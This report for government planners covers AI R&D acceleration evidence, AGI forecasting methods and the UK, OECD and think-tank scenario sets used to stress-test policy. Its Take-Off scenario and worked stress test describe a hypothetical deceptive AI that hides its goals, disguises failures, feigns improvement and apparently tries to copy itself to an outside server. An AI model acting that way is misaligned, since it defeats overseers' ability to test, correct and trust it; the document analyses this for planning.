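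If the first doubling takes a year, the results after three years are very different:

| Ratio *r* | Time for the first three doublings | Software gain after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24 and 48 months | 4-fold |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 8-fold |
| 2 | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | 64-fold |

If the ratio is above one, each doubling takes less time than the last until the software approaches some physical limit, while if it is below one, each doubling takes longer and progress fades. For the economy as a whole, the growth equation's exponents imply a ratio of about 0.3 (0.75 ÷ 2.4). Estimates for several kinds of software are generally above one, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think an accelerating loop is about as likely as not. They also think software could improve a lot, since language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does.

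Even odds may be slightly too high. In the past, programmers improved software while their computers were also getting faster, so some of the gains credited to research effort may have come from larger experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, the ratio could be lower. It could also start above one and fall as researchers use up the easy improvements.

The claim of a century of progress in a decade does not depend on the software loop, because the conservative scenario leaves it out. The loop matters to planners because it could run on chips a company already has, so outsiders would lose the warning they get from seeing new data centres built.

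### Evidence from the AI companies

According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's models in October 2026 were still well short of the skill at machine learning research that would trigger an internal alert. The model card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon lists the thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded different a month later, when he told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. He did not claim that the process runs on its own, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he had also said on DeepMind's podcast that AI agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and run experiments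 for the next Gemini model, but that full self-improvement is still far away.

Both accounts could be true, because AI can help researchers a good deal before it crosses either threshold. Still, an executive's interview about the company's own products is weak evidence of how much AI helps them.

METR staff found stronger evidence of acceleration during eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their central estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Using the 1.9 estimate, AI assistance would account for an increase to about 1.7 times the earlier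 pace.

Outsiders cannot fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A single doubling of pace also does not show that a self-sustaining loop has begun, because such a loop would require the pace to keep rising. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

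AI did much worse when it had to come up with the idea itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents tried to match a training method from a recent paper the models had never seen. The method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the method's gains. This is an early result based on one method, but it fits the wider pattern of AI improving more slowly at work that needs judgment, and parity depends on that kind of work.

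Even a doubled pace would be serious for planners, because a government programme that takes two years would have to cope with what used to be four years of progress.

### Which problems can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling would noticeably change how well the future goes. Their list includes:

- AI systems taking control from people
- new weapons, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of insect-sized drones
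- small groups using AI to seize power, or to make a regime's values permanent
- the moral and legal status of AI systems
- claims to resources in space
- competition that rewards the most reckless companies or countries
- damage to public reasoning from AI-generated persuasion
- sharing the wealth that AI could create.

A sceptic might say that only the first needs attention now. If developers fail to align very capable AI (make it reliably pursue the goals people intend), it will take over and nothing else will matter. If they succeed, it can solve the other problems. The authors agree that some work can wait, but they ask whether a problem will arrive, or the chance to act on it will pass, before AI can help.

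| Approach | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | AI takeover, new weapons, seizures of power, damage to public reasoning | The problem may arrive before AI can solve it |
| Prepare now | Space law, the status of AI systems, agreements to share power | The chance to act may close early |
| Mostly wait | Nanotechnology, technology that reshapes human preferences, searching for drugs by hand | The problem comes late, or AI will soon do the work much better |

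Opportunities to act are lost early for several reasons. Treaties take years to negotiate, and early rules tend to last, as the Outer Space Treaty has for nearly 60 years. Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but once one of them has the most powerful AI, it has little reason to make that deal. The risk of a seizure of power is the clearest reason to act early, because whoever seized power would also control the AI that might otherwise help restore the balance.

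### What the authors recommend

Many of the recommendations would improve decisions whatever the problem turns out to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to let civil servants who do sensitive work use the best models, and to train these staff before a crisis. They want developers to build AI tools for forecasting, checking arguments and advising officials, and to decide in advance how a model should behave in high-stakes conflicts, such as when a president gives it an order that may be unconstitutional. Governments could also agree on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

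Other proposals in the paper concern who holds power. It suggests spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping access to frontier models broad. It also suggests that machine learning researchers form a union while companies still need them, and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. For less familiar problems, it proposes research on which rights AI systems should have, and international agreements on space resources that could take effect only once an intelligence explosion begins.

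The argument for acting under uncertainty is that little would be lost by making many of these preparations even if the intelligence explosion never came, just as people buy home insurance before they see any smoke. This is convincing for staff training, secure access to models and rules for conflicting orders, which would be useful even if AI research only doubled in speed.

The case is much less convincing for some of the proposals to slow the explosion. One is to speed up software research now, so that less room for sudden improvement remains later. If the feedback loop is weak, this would use up preparation time to prevent an explosion that would not have happened anyway. Another is for a leading country and its allies to build a large enough lead to be able to pause, which could produce the concentration of power that the paper aims to prevent. Mandatory testing before release is easier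 to defend because governments would have reason to require it at any pace of progress, though according to the paper it would probably need international agreement to be effective.

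## How far planners can rely on forecasts of advanced AI

Planners who accept that AI could soon speed up its own development still have to decide when to expect this. Many experts forecast a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasts current in 2026 range from 2027 to the 2060s or later. Some of that range reflects disagreement about the technology, but a surprising amount comes from differences in how forecasters define AGI and word their questions.

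### How forecasters produce a date

In an expert survey, researchers ask specialists for the date by which a milestone has a 50% chance of having happened, and usually report the median answer. Knowing the technology does not make specialists good at predicting it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites an analysis of 95 past AI predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Forecasters also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction.

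Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine predictions from many people and score them for accuracy. Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These platforms need outcomes that can be checked, so they define AGI more narrowly than most surveys do, which probably makes their dates earlier.

Compute-based models forecast when developers will have enough computation to train advanced AI. In a 2020 report known as "Biological Anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs and projected when developers would have a comparable amount for training a model. Cotra's median date was around 2050, and later analyses with newer data give dates around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold error in the estimate moves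 the date by only 18 months. If growth slows to one doubling every two years, the same error moves the date by nearly seven years, and a thousandfold error moves it by 20 years.

Extrapolating a trend, such as the one in METR's time horizons, does not require an estimate of the brain's computing power. But someone has to decide what task length would count as AGI, and there is no agreed answer.

### What experts, the public and Anthropic's staff expect

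The most careful recent survey comes from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, gives results from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
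- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again on that assumption. Without it, the chances are lower:

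by 2039: 80% × 25% = 20%

by 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%

Multiplying the medians from two questions gives only an approximate answer, but it suggests that the typical expert does not reach even odds until the late 2050s. The question also asks panellists to predict one another's judgment, and such predictions are easy to misreport. After critics found an error in how the institute had presented an earlier question of this kind, the institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

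The definition requires AI to outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation, so the milestone would remain unmet if AI fell short in just one. A planner worried about cyberattacks or engineered pathogens should not treat 2050 as the deadline, because a model could become dangerous in those fields long before it met this definition.

In an August 2026 Anthropic survey, 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, and reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do today. When the researchers put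 people's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% among the public and 17.1% among staff.

Anthropic's employees see new models early and use them heavily, so their expectations reflect some information the public lacks. But they also chose to work at an AI company, and many presumably gain if it succeeds. Their answers are compatible with the expert panel's, since AI could make a great discovery in one field decades before it outperforms professionals in every field.

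### How wording changes the answer

Forecasts of advanced AI can vary greatly with the definition used. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, because jobs consist of tasks. Slow adoption might account for part of it, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, but firms would have little reason to wait decades to use machines that were better at everything. The respondents were probably reacting at least partly to the wording. Even when the definition stayed the same, different wordings moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

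A similar survey in 2022 had produced median dates of 2060 and 2164, so the medians became 13 and 48 years earlier in a single year. The later survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, and people still quote it as recent, but its 2047 figure is now mainly of historical interest because the respondents answered before the first reasoning models existed.

Forecasters also differ in which stage of development they are predicting. Computer scientists usually predict when a capability will first exist, perhaps only inside one company, while economists usually predict when it will have a visible effect on wages or output. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

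### RAND's assessment of the methods

The RAND review, published in April 2026, is a broad synthesis of public forecasts, not a systematic review. It draws much of its material from blogs, forecasting platforms and research organisations' websites, where most of this work appears. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models wrote most of the text. The researchers supplied outlines, revised the drafts and checked every citation, and they report removing some references to papers that did not exist. Several models could still share errors or omissions that the researchers missed, so the review is more useful as a guide to the arguments than as independent evidence.

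Its most useful product for planners is a ranking of signals about the path of AI:

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | More compute does not guarantee more ability |
| Investment in AI | High | Investors can be wrong, and bubbles happen |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
| Scaling laws (performance improving predictably with compute and data) | Medium | They may fail if methods change |
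| Specific dates for AGI | Low | Forecasters have no track record on AGI |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict a date. The high rating for company investment looks overstated, because the companies that invest most are often the ones that forecast AGI soonest, so their spending does not independently confirm their forecasts. The high rating for the direction of change in forecasts also looks overstated, because many forecasters read the same evidence and talk to one another.

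### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known forecast of early AGI is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, an AI company fully automates coding and then, during 2027, develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The story ends either in human extinction or in a small group gaining irreversible power. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the team depicted what it considered most likely on large questions such as timing. He said it also had to choose details it thought unlikely, such as the goals that its fictional AI develops, which it gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

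The team has since revised its dates several times. Its forecasts mostly concern two milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher", the later milestone, is AI so capable that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

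| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario puts coding automation and superintelligence in 2027, while Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder is 2030 |
| February 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is 2029, and Lifland's is in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo sees a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
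| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers exaggerated the first revision by comparing the team's old mode with its new median. The mode is the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, and the median is the year by which the chance that it has arrived reaches 50%. If a forecaster thinks AGI might take many decades, the median can be years later than the mode in the same forecast.

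In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their scenario against events and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They had overestimated progress on a coding benchmark, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025 when the best model scored 74.5%. They had underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion against their forecast of $18 billion. By August they put the overall pace at 70% to 90%.

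Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain their preferred method for dating the automated coder. It extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that the gain above normal speed, uplift minus one, grows exponentially:

months left = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that an automated coder would require an uplift of 20, and that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives a date of May 2028. If uplift was instead 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, reaching 19 takes 33 months and the date moves to May 2029.

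Two other methods, which extrapolate revenue and METR's time horizons, gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project found this somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the assumptions for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Less than three months later, METR's study of Anthropic led the team to conclude that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Even the most aggressive version of the team's August model had put the chance of this by November below 4% (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Either the model left out something important or METR's estimate is too high. The team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though its separate calculations range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Revising the forecast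 after such a surprise was reasonable, but the largest single reason for the change was a study of one company, which had redacted much of the evidence, so the date could easily move back.

### Why a good record elsewhere may not help

People can judge a weather forecaster by comparing hundreds of forecasts with the weather. If it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a comparable record of predicting it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most superforecasters finished in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's geopolitical forecasting tournament. Their skill at geopolitical forecasting may not carry over to a technology without precedent.

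A few related forecasts can already be checked, and several were too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how long a task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The experts also expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030, but even at the older rate of one doubling in task length every seven months, a model would reach them in early 2027.

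In 2025 the same panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). Few of the more doubtful experts can have expected this within about a year, but it does not prove them wrong, because an event with a 30% chance can still happen.

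Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. In a separate survey about 2025, they predicted a score of 88% on the same coding benchmark by December, but the best model scored 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue, however, by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts, so short-term results can provide some evidence about who is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

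In March 2025, Anthropic forecast that what it calls powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this forecast to be clearly proven wrong by mid-2027. A failed prediction would be evidence against Anthropic's forecasting, but much weaker evidence about whether such systems might arrive in 2029.

Forecasters' errors may also be correlated. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks a group of public forecasters. Only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may simply have responded to the same news. But forecasters and AI companies also share social networks and incentives, so ten similar forecasts may contain little more information than two or three.

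Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth in chip complexity became a target that the semiconductor industry worked to meet. A forecast of early AGI may attract money and talent that speed up its development, or alarm governments into slowing it down. Since August the AI Futures Project has avoided this complication by forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. Planners can use its dates as an early bound, but the dates are harder to check, because after any deliberate slowdown nobody could tell whether the original date was right.

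### Using forecasts to build scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. They compare this with defence planning, where a government prepares for a conflict over Taiwan without first settling how likely it is. A scenario deserves attention if it is plausible, would have serious consequences and would strain existing preparations.

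A government could, for example, write one scenario in which AI takes over most AI research in 2027, another in which this happens around 2040, and a third in which progress stalls until after 2060. In the first, the government would have too little time to pass new laws or recruit, so it would have to rely on measures that existing staff can take under existing law. In the other two, it would have time to build new institutions, but would need to keep them funded and competent for years before they were most needed.

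The review also recommends conditional forecasts, which estimate how an outcome would change if a government acted. An estimate that a policy would cut the chance of a disaster from 20% to 10% is far more useful to a minister than the 20% figure alone, because it measures the policy's effect. Forecasters have no better record on such questions, though. Sarma and colleagues advise timing each policy according to the evidence most relevant to it.

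Planners who use scenarios still need some probabilities. A government with a limited budget has to divide its spending between the 2027 scenario and the others, based partly on how likely it thinks each one is. It can do this with rough ranges, and it should check whether its plan would change if the date moved by five years. If the plan would stay the same, a more precise forecast adds very little.

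## How sets of scenarios are built and used to test policy

A government that plans with scenarios has to choose a few futures from a very large number. Officials who choose by instinct will probably pick several versions of the future they already expect. The UK government, the OECD and a European think tank have each used more systematic methods to build their AI scenarios.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

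The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) began as a rapid project for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The office identified five "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that are both important to the future of AI and hard to predict:

- how capable AI systems become
- who owns them and who can use them
- how safe they are
- how much people and businesses use them
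- how far countries cooperate.

It gave each of five uncertainties two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, such as low or high capability, which makes 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations.

To reduce that number, the office used morphological analysis, a technique for working out which values of several variables could plausibly occur together. Analysts compare outcomes two at a time, because a combination is incoherent if any two of its outcomes contradict each other. With five uncertainties there are 40 pairs, and rejecting one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations. For example, an analyst who believes that firms would never widely adopt unsafe AI would delete every future in which they do.

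This left 13 combinations. According to the second edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. They did not vote on likelihood, so the final five are weak evidence of what the experts expected to happen.

### The five scenarios of the 2026 edition

The office published the second edition in June 2026. It now treats job losses separately from adoption, for a total of six uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5. These scores allow 15,625 combinations, and the office did not work through them all. It rewrote its earlier scenarios using new evidence, workshops and peer review, and replaced one of them.

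| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and good data. People use AI widely but give it little autonomy. Open Frontier has the same level of capability, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, nearly match the best closed ones. Many companies and countries compete, prices are low, and attackers generally have the advantage over defenders.

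In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks. Allied countries agree on safety standards, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but firms use it to replace staff. Two US companies supply almost the whole market, UK unemployment rises to recession levels, and much of the profit goes abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading AI has acquired hidden goals during training and controls critical systems, and the United States and China are in an arms race.

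The Slow Burn and Take-Off scenarios differ by four points on capability and on job displacement, and by three on security and adoption. In Slow Burn, a retraining scheme would serve mostly junior staff in a few industries, such as software and accountancy. In Take-Off, every job that consists of mental work is exposed and only half of the people AI replaces find new jobs, so a scheme designed for Slow Burn would be overwhelmed there.

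Slow Burn and Take-Off score only one point apart on access, but for opposite reasons. In Slow Burn, companies compete on price and open-weight models catch up. In Take-Off, a partnership between the US government and leading companies decides who may use the best systems, and everyone else waits. The scores don't capture this difference, so users also need to read the stories.

The office defines low scores relative to what is plausible by 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026. Even in the Slow Burn scenario, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts at cybersecurity, so a department would still need to prepare for it.

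### How quickly the scenarios aged

An annex to the second edition matches each new scenario with its closest predecessor and explains the main changes.

| First edition | Second edition | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1 and access rises |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
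| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1 and cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Partly merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth, a more hopeful scenario, takes its place |

The annex gives Slow Burn's new access score as 2, although the scenario lists it as 3. More seriously, the scale changed between editions, so comparing scores alone is misleading. The first edition's "Wild West" had "moderately capable" systems and a capability score of 3. Open Frontier has far stronger AI but a score of 1, because it represents a slowdown from a higher starting point.

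The first edition also had no scenario that combined very unsafe AI with very wide use. Its two least safe scenarios scored 2 and 3 for use, and its most widely used AI scored 4 for safety. Take-Off now combines a security score of 1 with an adoption score of 4. A department that tested its plans only against the original five scenarios would have missed this combination, which is arguably the most dangerous.

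The first edition warned that parts of it might soon become dated, and the office did not publish it until April 2025, 17 months after the summit. The second edition is becoming dated too. In its slowest trajectory, AI in 2030 can complete software and cybersecurity tasks that would take an experienced person days. METR's November 2026 figure of 27 hours is already more than three working days. That figure covers only checkable tasks, so the whole scenario has not arrived, but the software capabilities it describes for 2030 were largely in place five months after the edition was published.

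The underlying uncertainties have dated much less than the stories. The office reviewed all five uncertainties and kept them, though it renamed and rearranged some. A government could therefore keep the same framework for several years and update the capability levels at least once a year.

### Four trajectories and ten endings

The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes only how capable AI might become. It sets out four trajectories and illustrates each with a historical parallel and an estimate of the software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate by mid-2030.

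| Trajectory | Length of software task by mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress slows | 2 days | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | 24 days | Computer chips, which doubled in power about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | More than a month | DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

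These are 24-hour days, so "24 days" means 576 hours, or about three and a half months of full-time work. The "continues" figure assumes one doubling every seven months. For "slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and for "accelerates", each takes 10% less. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% relatively arbitrary. At 30%, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3% it might not arrive until 2034.

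The OECD paper's evidence ends in October 2025, and its four-hour figure for "stalls" was out of date when the paper was published in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours that month, and adjusting for METR's new task set would raise the four-hour figure only to about seven. AI could still stall, but for software it would have to stall at a much higher level than in the scenario. If horizons keep doubling even at the older seven-month rate, public models will pass the two-day figure for "slows" around May 2027, three years earlier than in the scenario.

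Hobbs and colleagues also look beyond software, rating AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 means roughly human level. The systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. Because these abilities may not improve together, the paper adds eight variants. For example, "Forgetful AI" reasons well but struggles to retain anything it learns after training, and "Digital-Only AI" remains poor at physical tasks.

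*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, mainly varies whether automated research makes progress fast or progress stays gradual, and whether one developer dominates or many compete. Each of its five core scenarios has two endings, which lets a planner see how much depends on a single event. In the Plateau scenario, developers run out of good training data and a leading company stakes everything on a final, enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints and people get used to cheap, modest AI. In the other, it succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model openly, and hackers remove its safeguards.

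These stories are based on a larger morphological analysis. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team ruled out combinations containing pairs or triplets of answers that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

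### Why the UK and OECD sets carry no probabilities

The UK office did not assess how likely each scenario is, treating that as outside the scope of its report. Its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the future could combine parts of several or move from one to another. For instance, a breakthrough in the 2030s could turn Slow Burn into Take-Off. Probabilities for overlapping scenarios would not have to add up to 100% and would be hard to interpret.

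Any exact combination of outcomes is also unlikely. If each of the six uncertainties were equally likely to turn out high or low, independently of the others, each combination would have a 1 in 64 chance, or less than 2%. A minister who heard that Take-Off had a 2% chance might dismiss it, even if the chance of a similar outcome was much higher.

The OECD team's reason was more basic. It did not think anyone could estimate the probabilities well. The nine experts it interviewed mostly expected AI in 2030 to be somewhere between "slows" and "continues", but all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible and had little confidence in their predictions. Some thought superintelligence was plausible by 2030, while others doubted AI would match people even within decades.

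This is a reasonable case against precise figures, but without any probabilities, readers may assume that all the scenarios are equally likely, which nobody has claimed, or quietly plan for the one they like best. A department that uses rough probabilities to divide its budget should assign them to broad outcomes, such as AI doing most AI research by 2030, rather than to entire scenarios.

### Backcasting, stress testing and shock testing

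The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In one of them, backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. This is useful mainly because it reveals deadlines that are closer than they seem. Suppose officials want independent experts, by 2030, to check every AI system that helps run the power grid. The checks might have to begin in 2029, which means hiring and training inspectors in 2028 and passing a law in 2027. Officials would then separate the steps the UK controls, such as passing the law, from those it can only influence, such as persuading a foreign developer to share information.

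In a stress test, officials run one policy through all five scenarios. They ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to start, stop or change now. The results show which measures are robust enough to start early.

Shock testing adds a surprise. The office suggests three kinds:

- a policy that people expected to work fails, such as safety checks that cannot cover everything a general-purpose system can do
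- a trend that people expected to continue stops, such as the leading companies' ability to catch up with one another
- something unexpected happens, such as worldwide support for common safety standards.

Officials then ask whether the shock makes some scenarios more likely and what they would need to cope. The last example is good news, but a government could be unprepared for that too, for instance with no draft treaty ready.

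The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for hospitals and care services. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and checked its versions in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others. The department argued that its question was how the UK would use and govern advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. Narrowing the set made the work manageable but removed Open Frontier, in which criminals and hostile states launch frequent AI-assisted attacks and rogue systems cause service outages. Hospitals would be obvious victims, so the department left out one of the most useful tests of its plans.

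### A worked stress test

Suppose the UK requires developers to submit every frontier model to government testers before public release, and can block any model that fails. The rule works fairly well in three of the scenarios. In Slow Burn, progress is slow enough for the testers to keep up. In Augmented Growth, allied governments have common standards and could share the work. In Transformation Economy, the testers deal mainly with two companies, although ministers might hesitate to block a model that much of the economy depends on.

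The rule fails in the Open Frontier scenario because there are too many developers and the UK has authority over too few of them. If three companies each released four models a year, the testers would have 12 to examine. At the same rate, 20 companies would release 80, not counting modified versions. Western regulation has little force over the leading Chinese systems in this scenario. A foreign developer could publish a model online without dealing with the UK, and British users could download it within hours.

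The version that passes the test may also differ from the version in use, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further and remove its safeguards. The government cannot recall a published model. Testers could check how easily the safeguards can be removed and keep testing popular modified versions after release. Testers would have some help, because open models let many more outsiders look for faults.

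In the Take-Off scenario there are few developers, but the test comes too late. The US government gets the leading systems first, the UK and other close intelligence allies get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. Under this rule, a model might already have spent half a year doing AI research, advising the military and running critical systems before it reached the British testers.

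An earlier test would not be enough, because the leading system in Take-Off is deceptive. It hides its goals, makes its failures look like isolated incidents, and appears to improve when developers try to fix it. Its internal reasoning is too opaque for anyone to check. A pass would mean little, and could do harm if it persuaded officials to give the system more power. The testers would need evidence that does not depend on the model's good behaviour, such as records of what it did inside the company. The UK could not compel access to this evidence, so it would need the United States to grant it.

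In both scenarios, it would help if the UK also limited what any AI system may control in power grids, hospitals and payment networks, even if the system has passed a test. The rule would apply to British operators, whom the government can regulate, rather than to foreign developers. It would reduce the damage from a modified open model or a deceptive closed one. However, operators would lose some efficiency and feel strong pressure to copy less cautious competitors abroad. In Slow Burn, where most organisations already limit AI's autonomy, the rule would reduce efficiency only slightly but would also bring little benefit.

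### What scenario sets hide

People often find a scenario more convincing as details are added, even though each detail makes it less probable. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Take-Off includes a leaked memo suggesting that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, which readers may remember longer than the scores. In a small public consultation that accompanied the first edition, people found AI's risks easier to imagine than its benefits. This probably reflects the material as well as the public's views, because the Government Office for Science had deliberately left out any largely favourable scenario.

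The office replies that its scenarios are not predictions and that using them requires some suspension of disbelief. That is fair, but a disclaimer does little to stop readers from treating a memorable story as a prediction. Several contrasting stories help more, as did adding Augmented Growth.

The choice of uncertainties matters even more, because it determines which problems planners can see. Job displacement is one of the six main uncertainties in the UK set. The Centre for Future Generations dropped job losses from its core list because it considered them a consequence of other factors, and dropped public backlash because it considered it a cause of those factors. Both decisions are defensible, but a labour ministry would learn much more from the UK set.

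The choice of which combinations to reject is just as important. With yes-or-no questions, rejecting a single pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations. The think tank left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse seemed more relevant to policymakers and the team wanted a manageable number of scenarios. A government that relied on this set alone could easily conclude that open models are always dangerous. The think tank acknowledges that such judgments are subjective and says it used internal debate and outside experts to challenge them.

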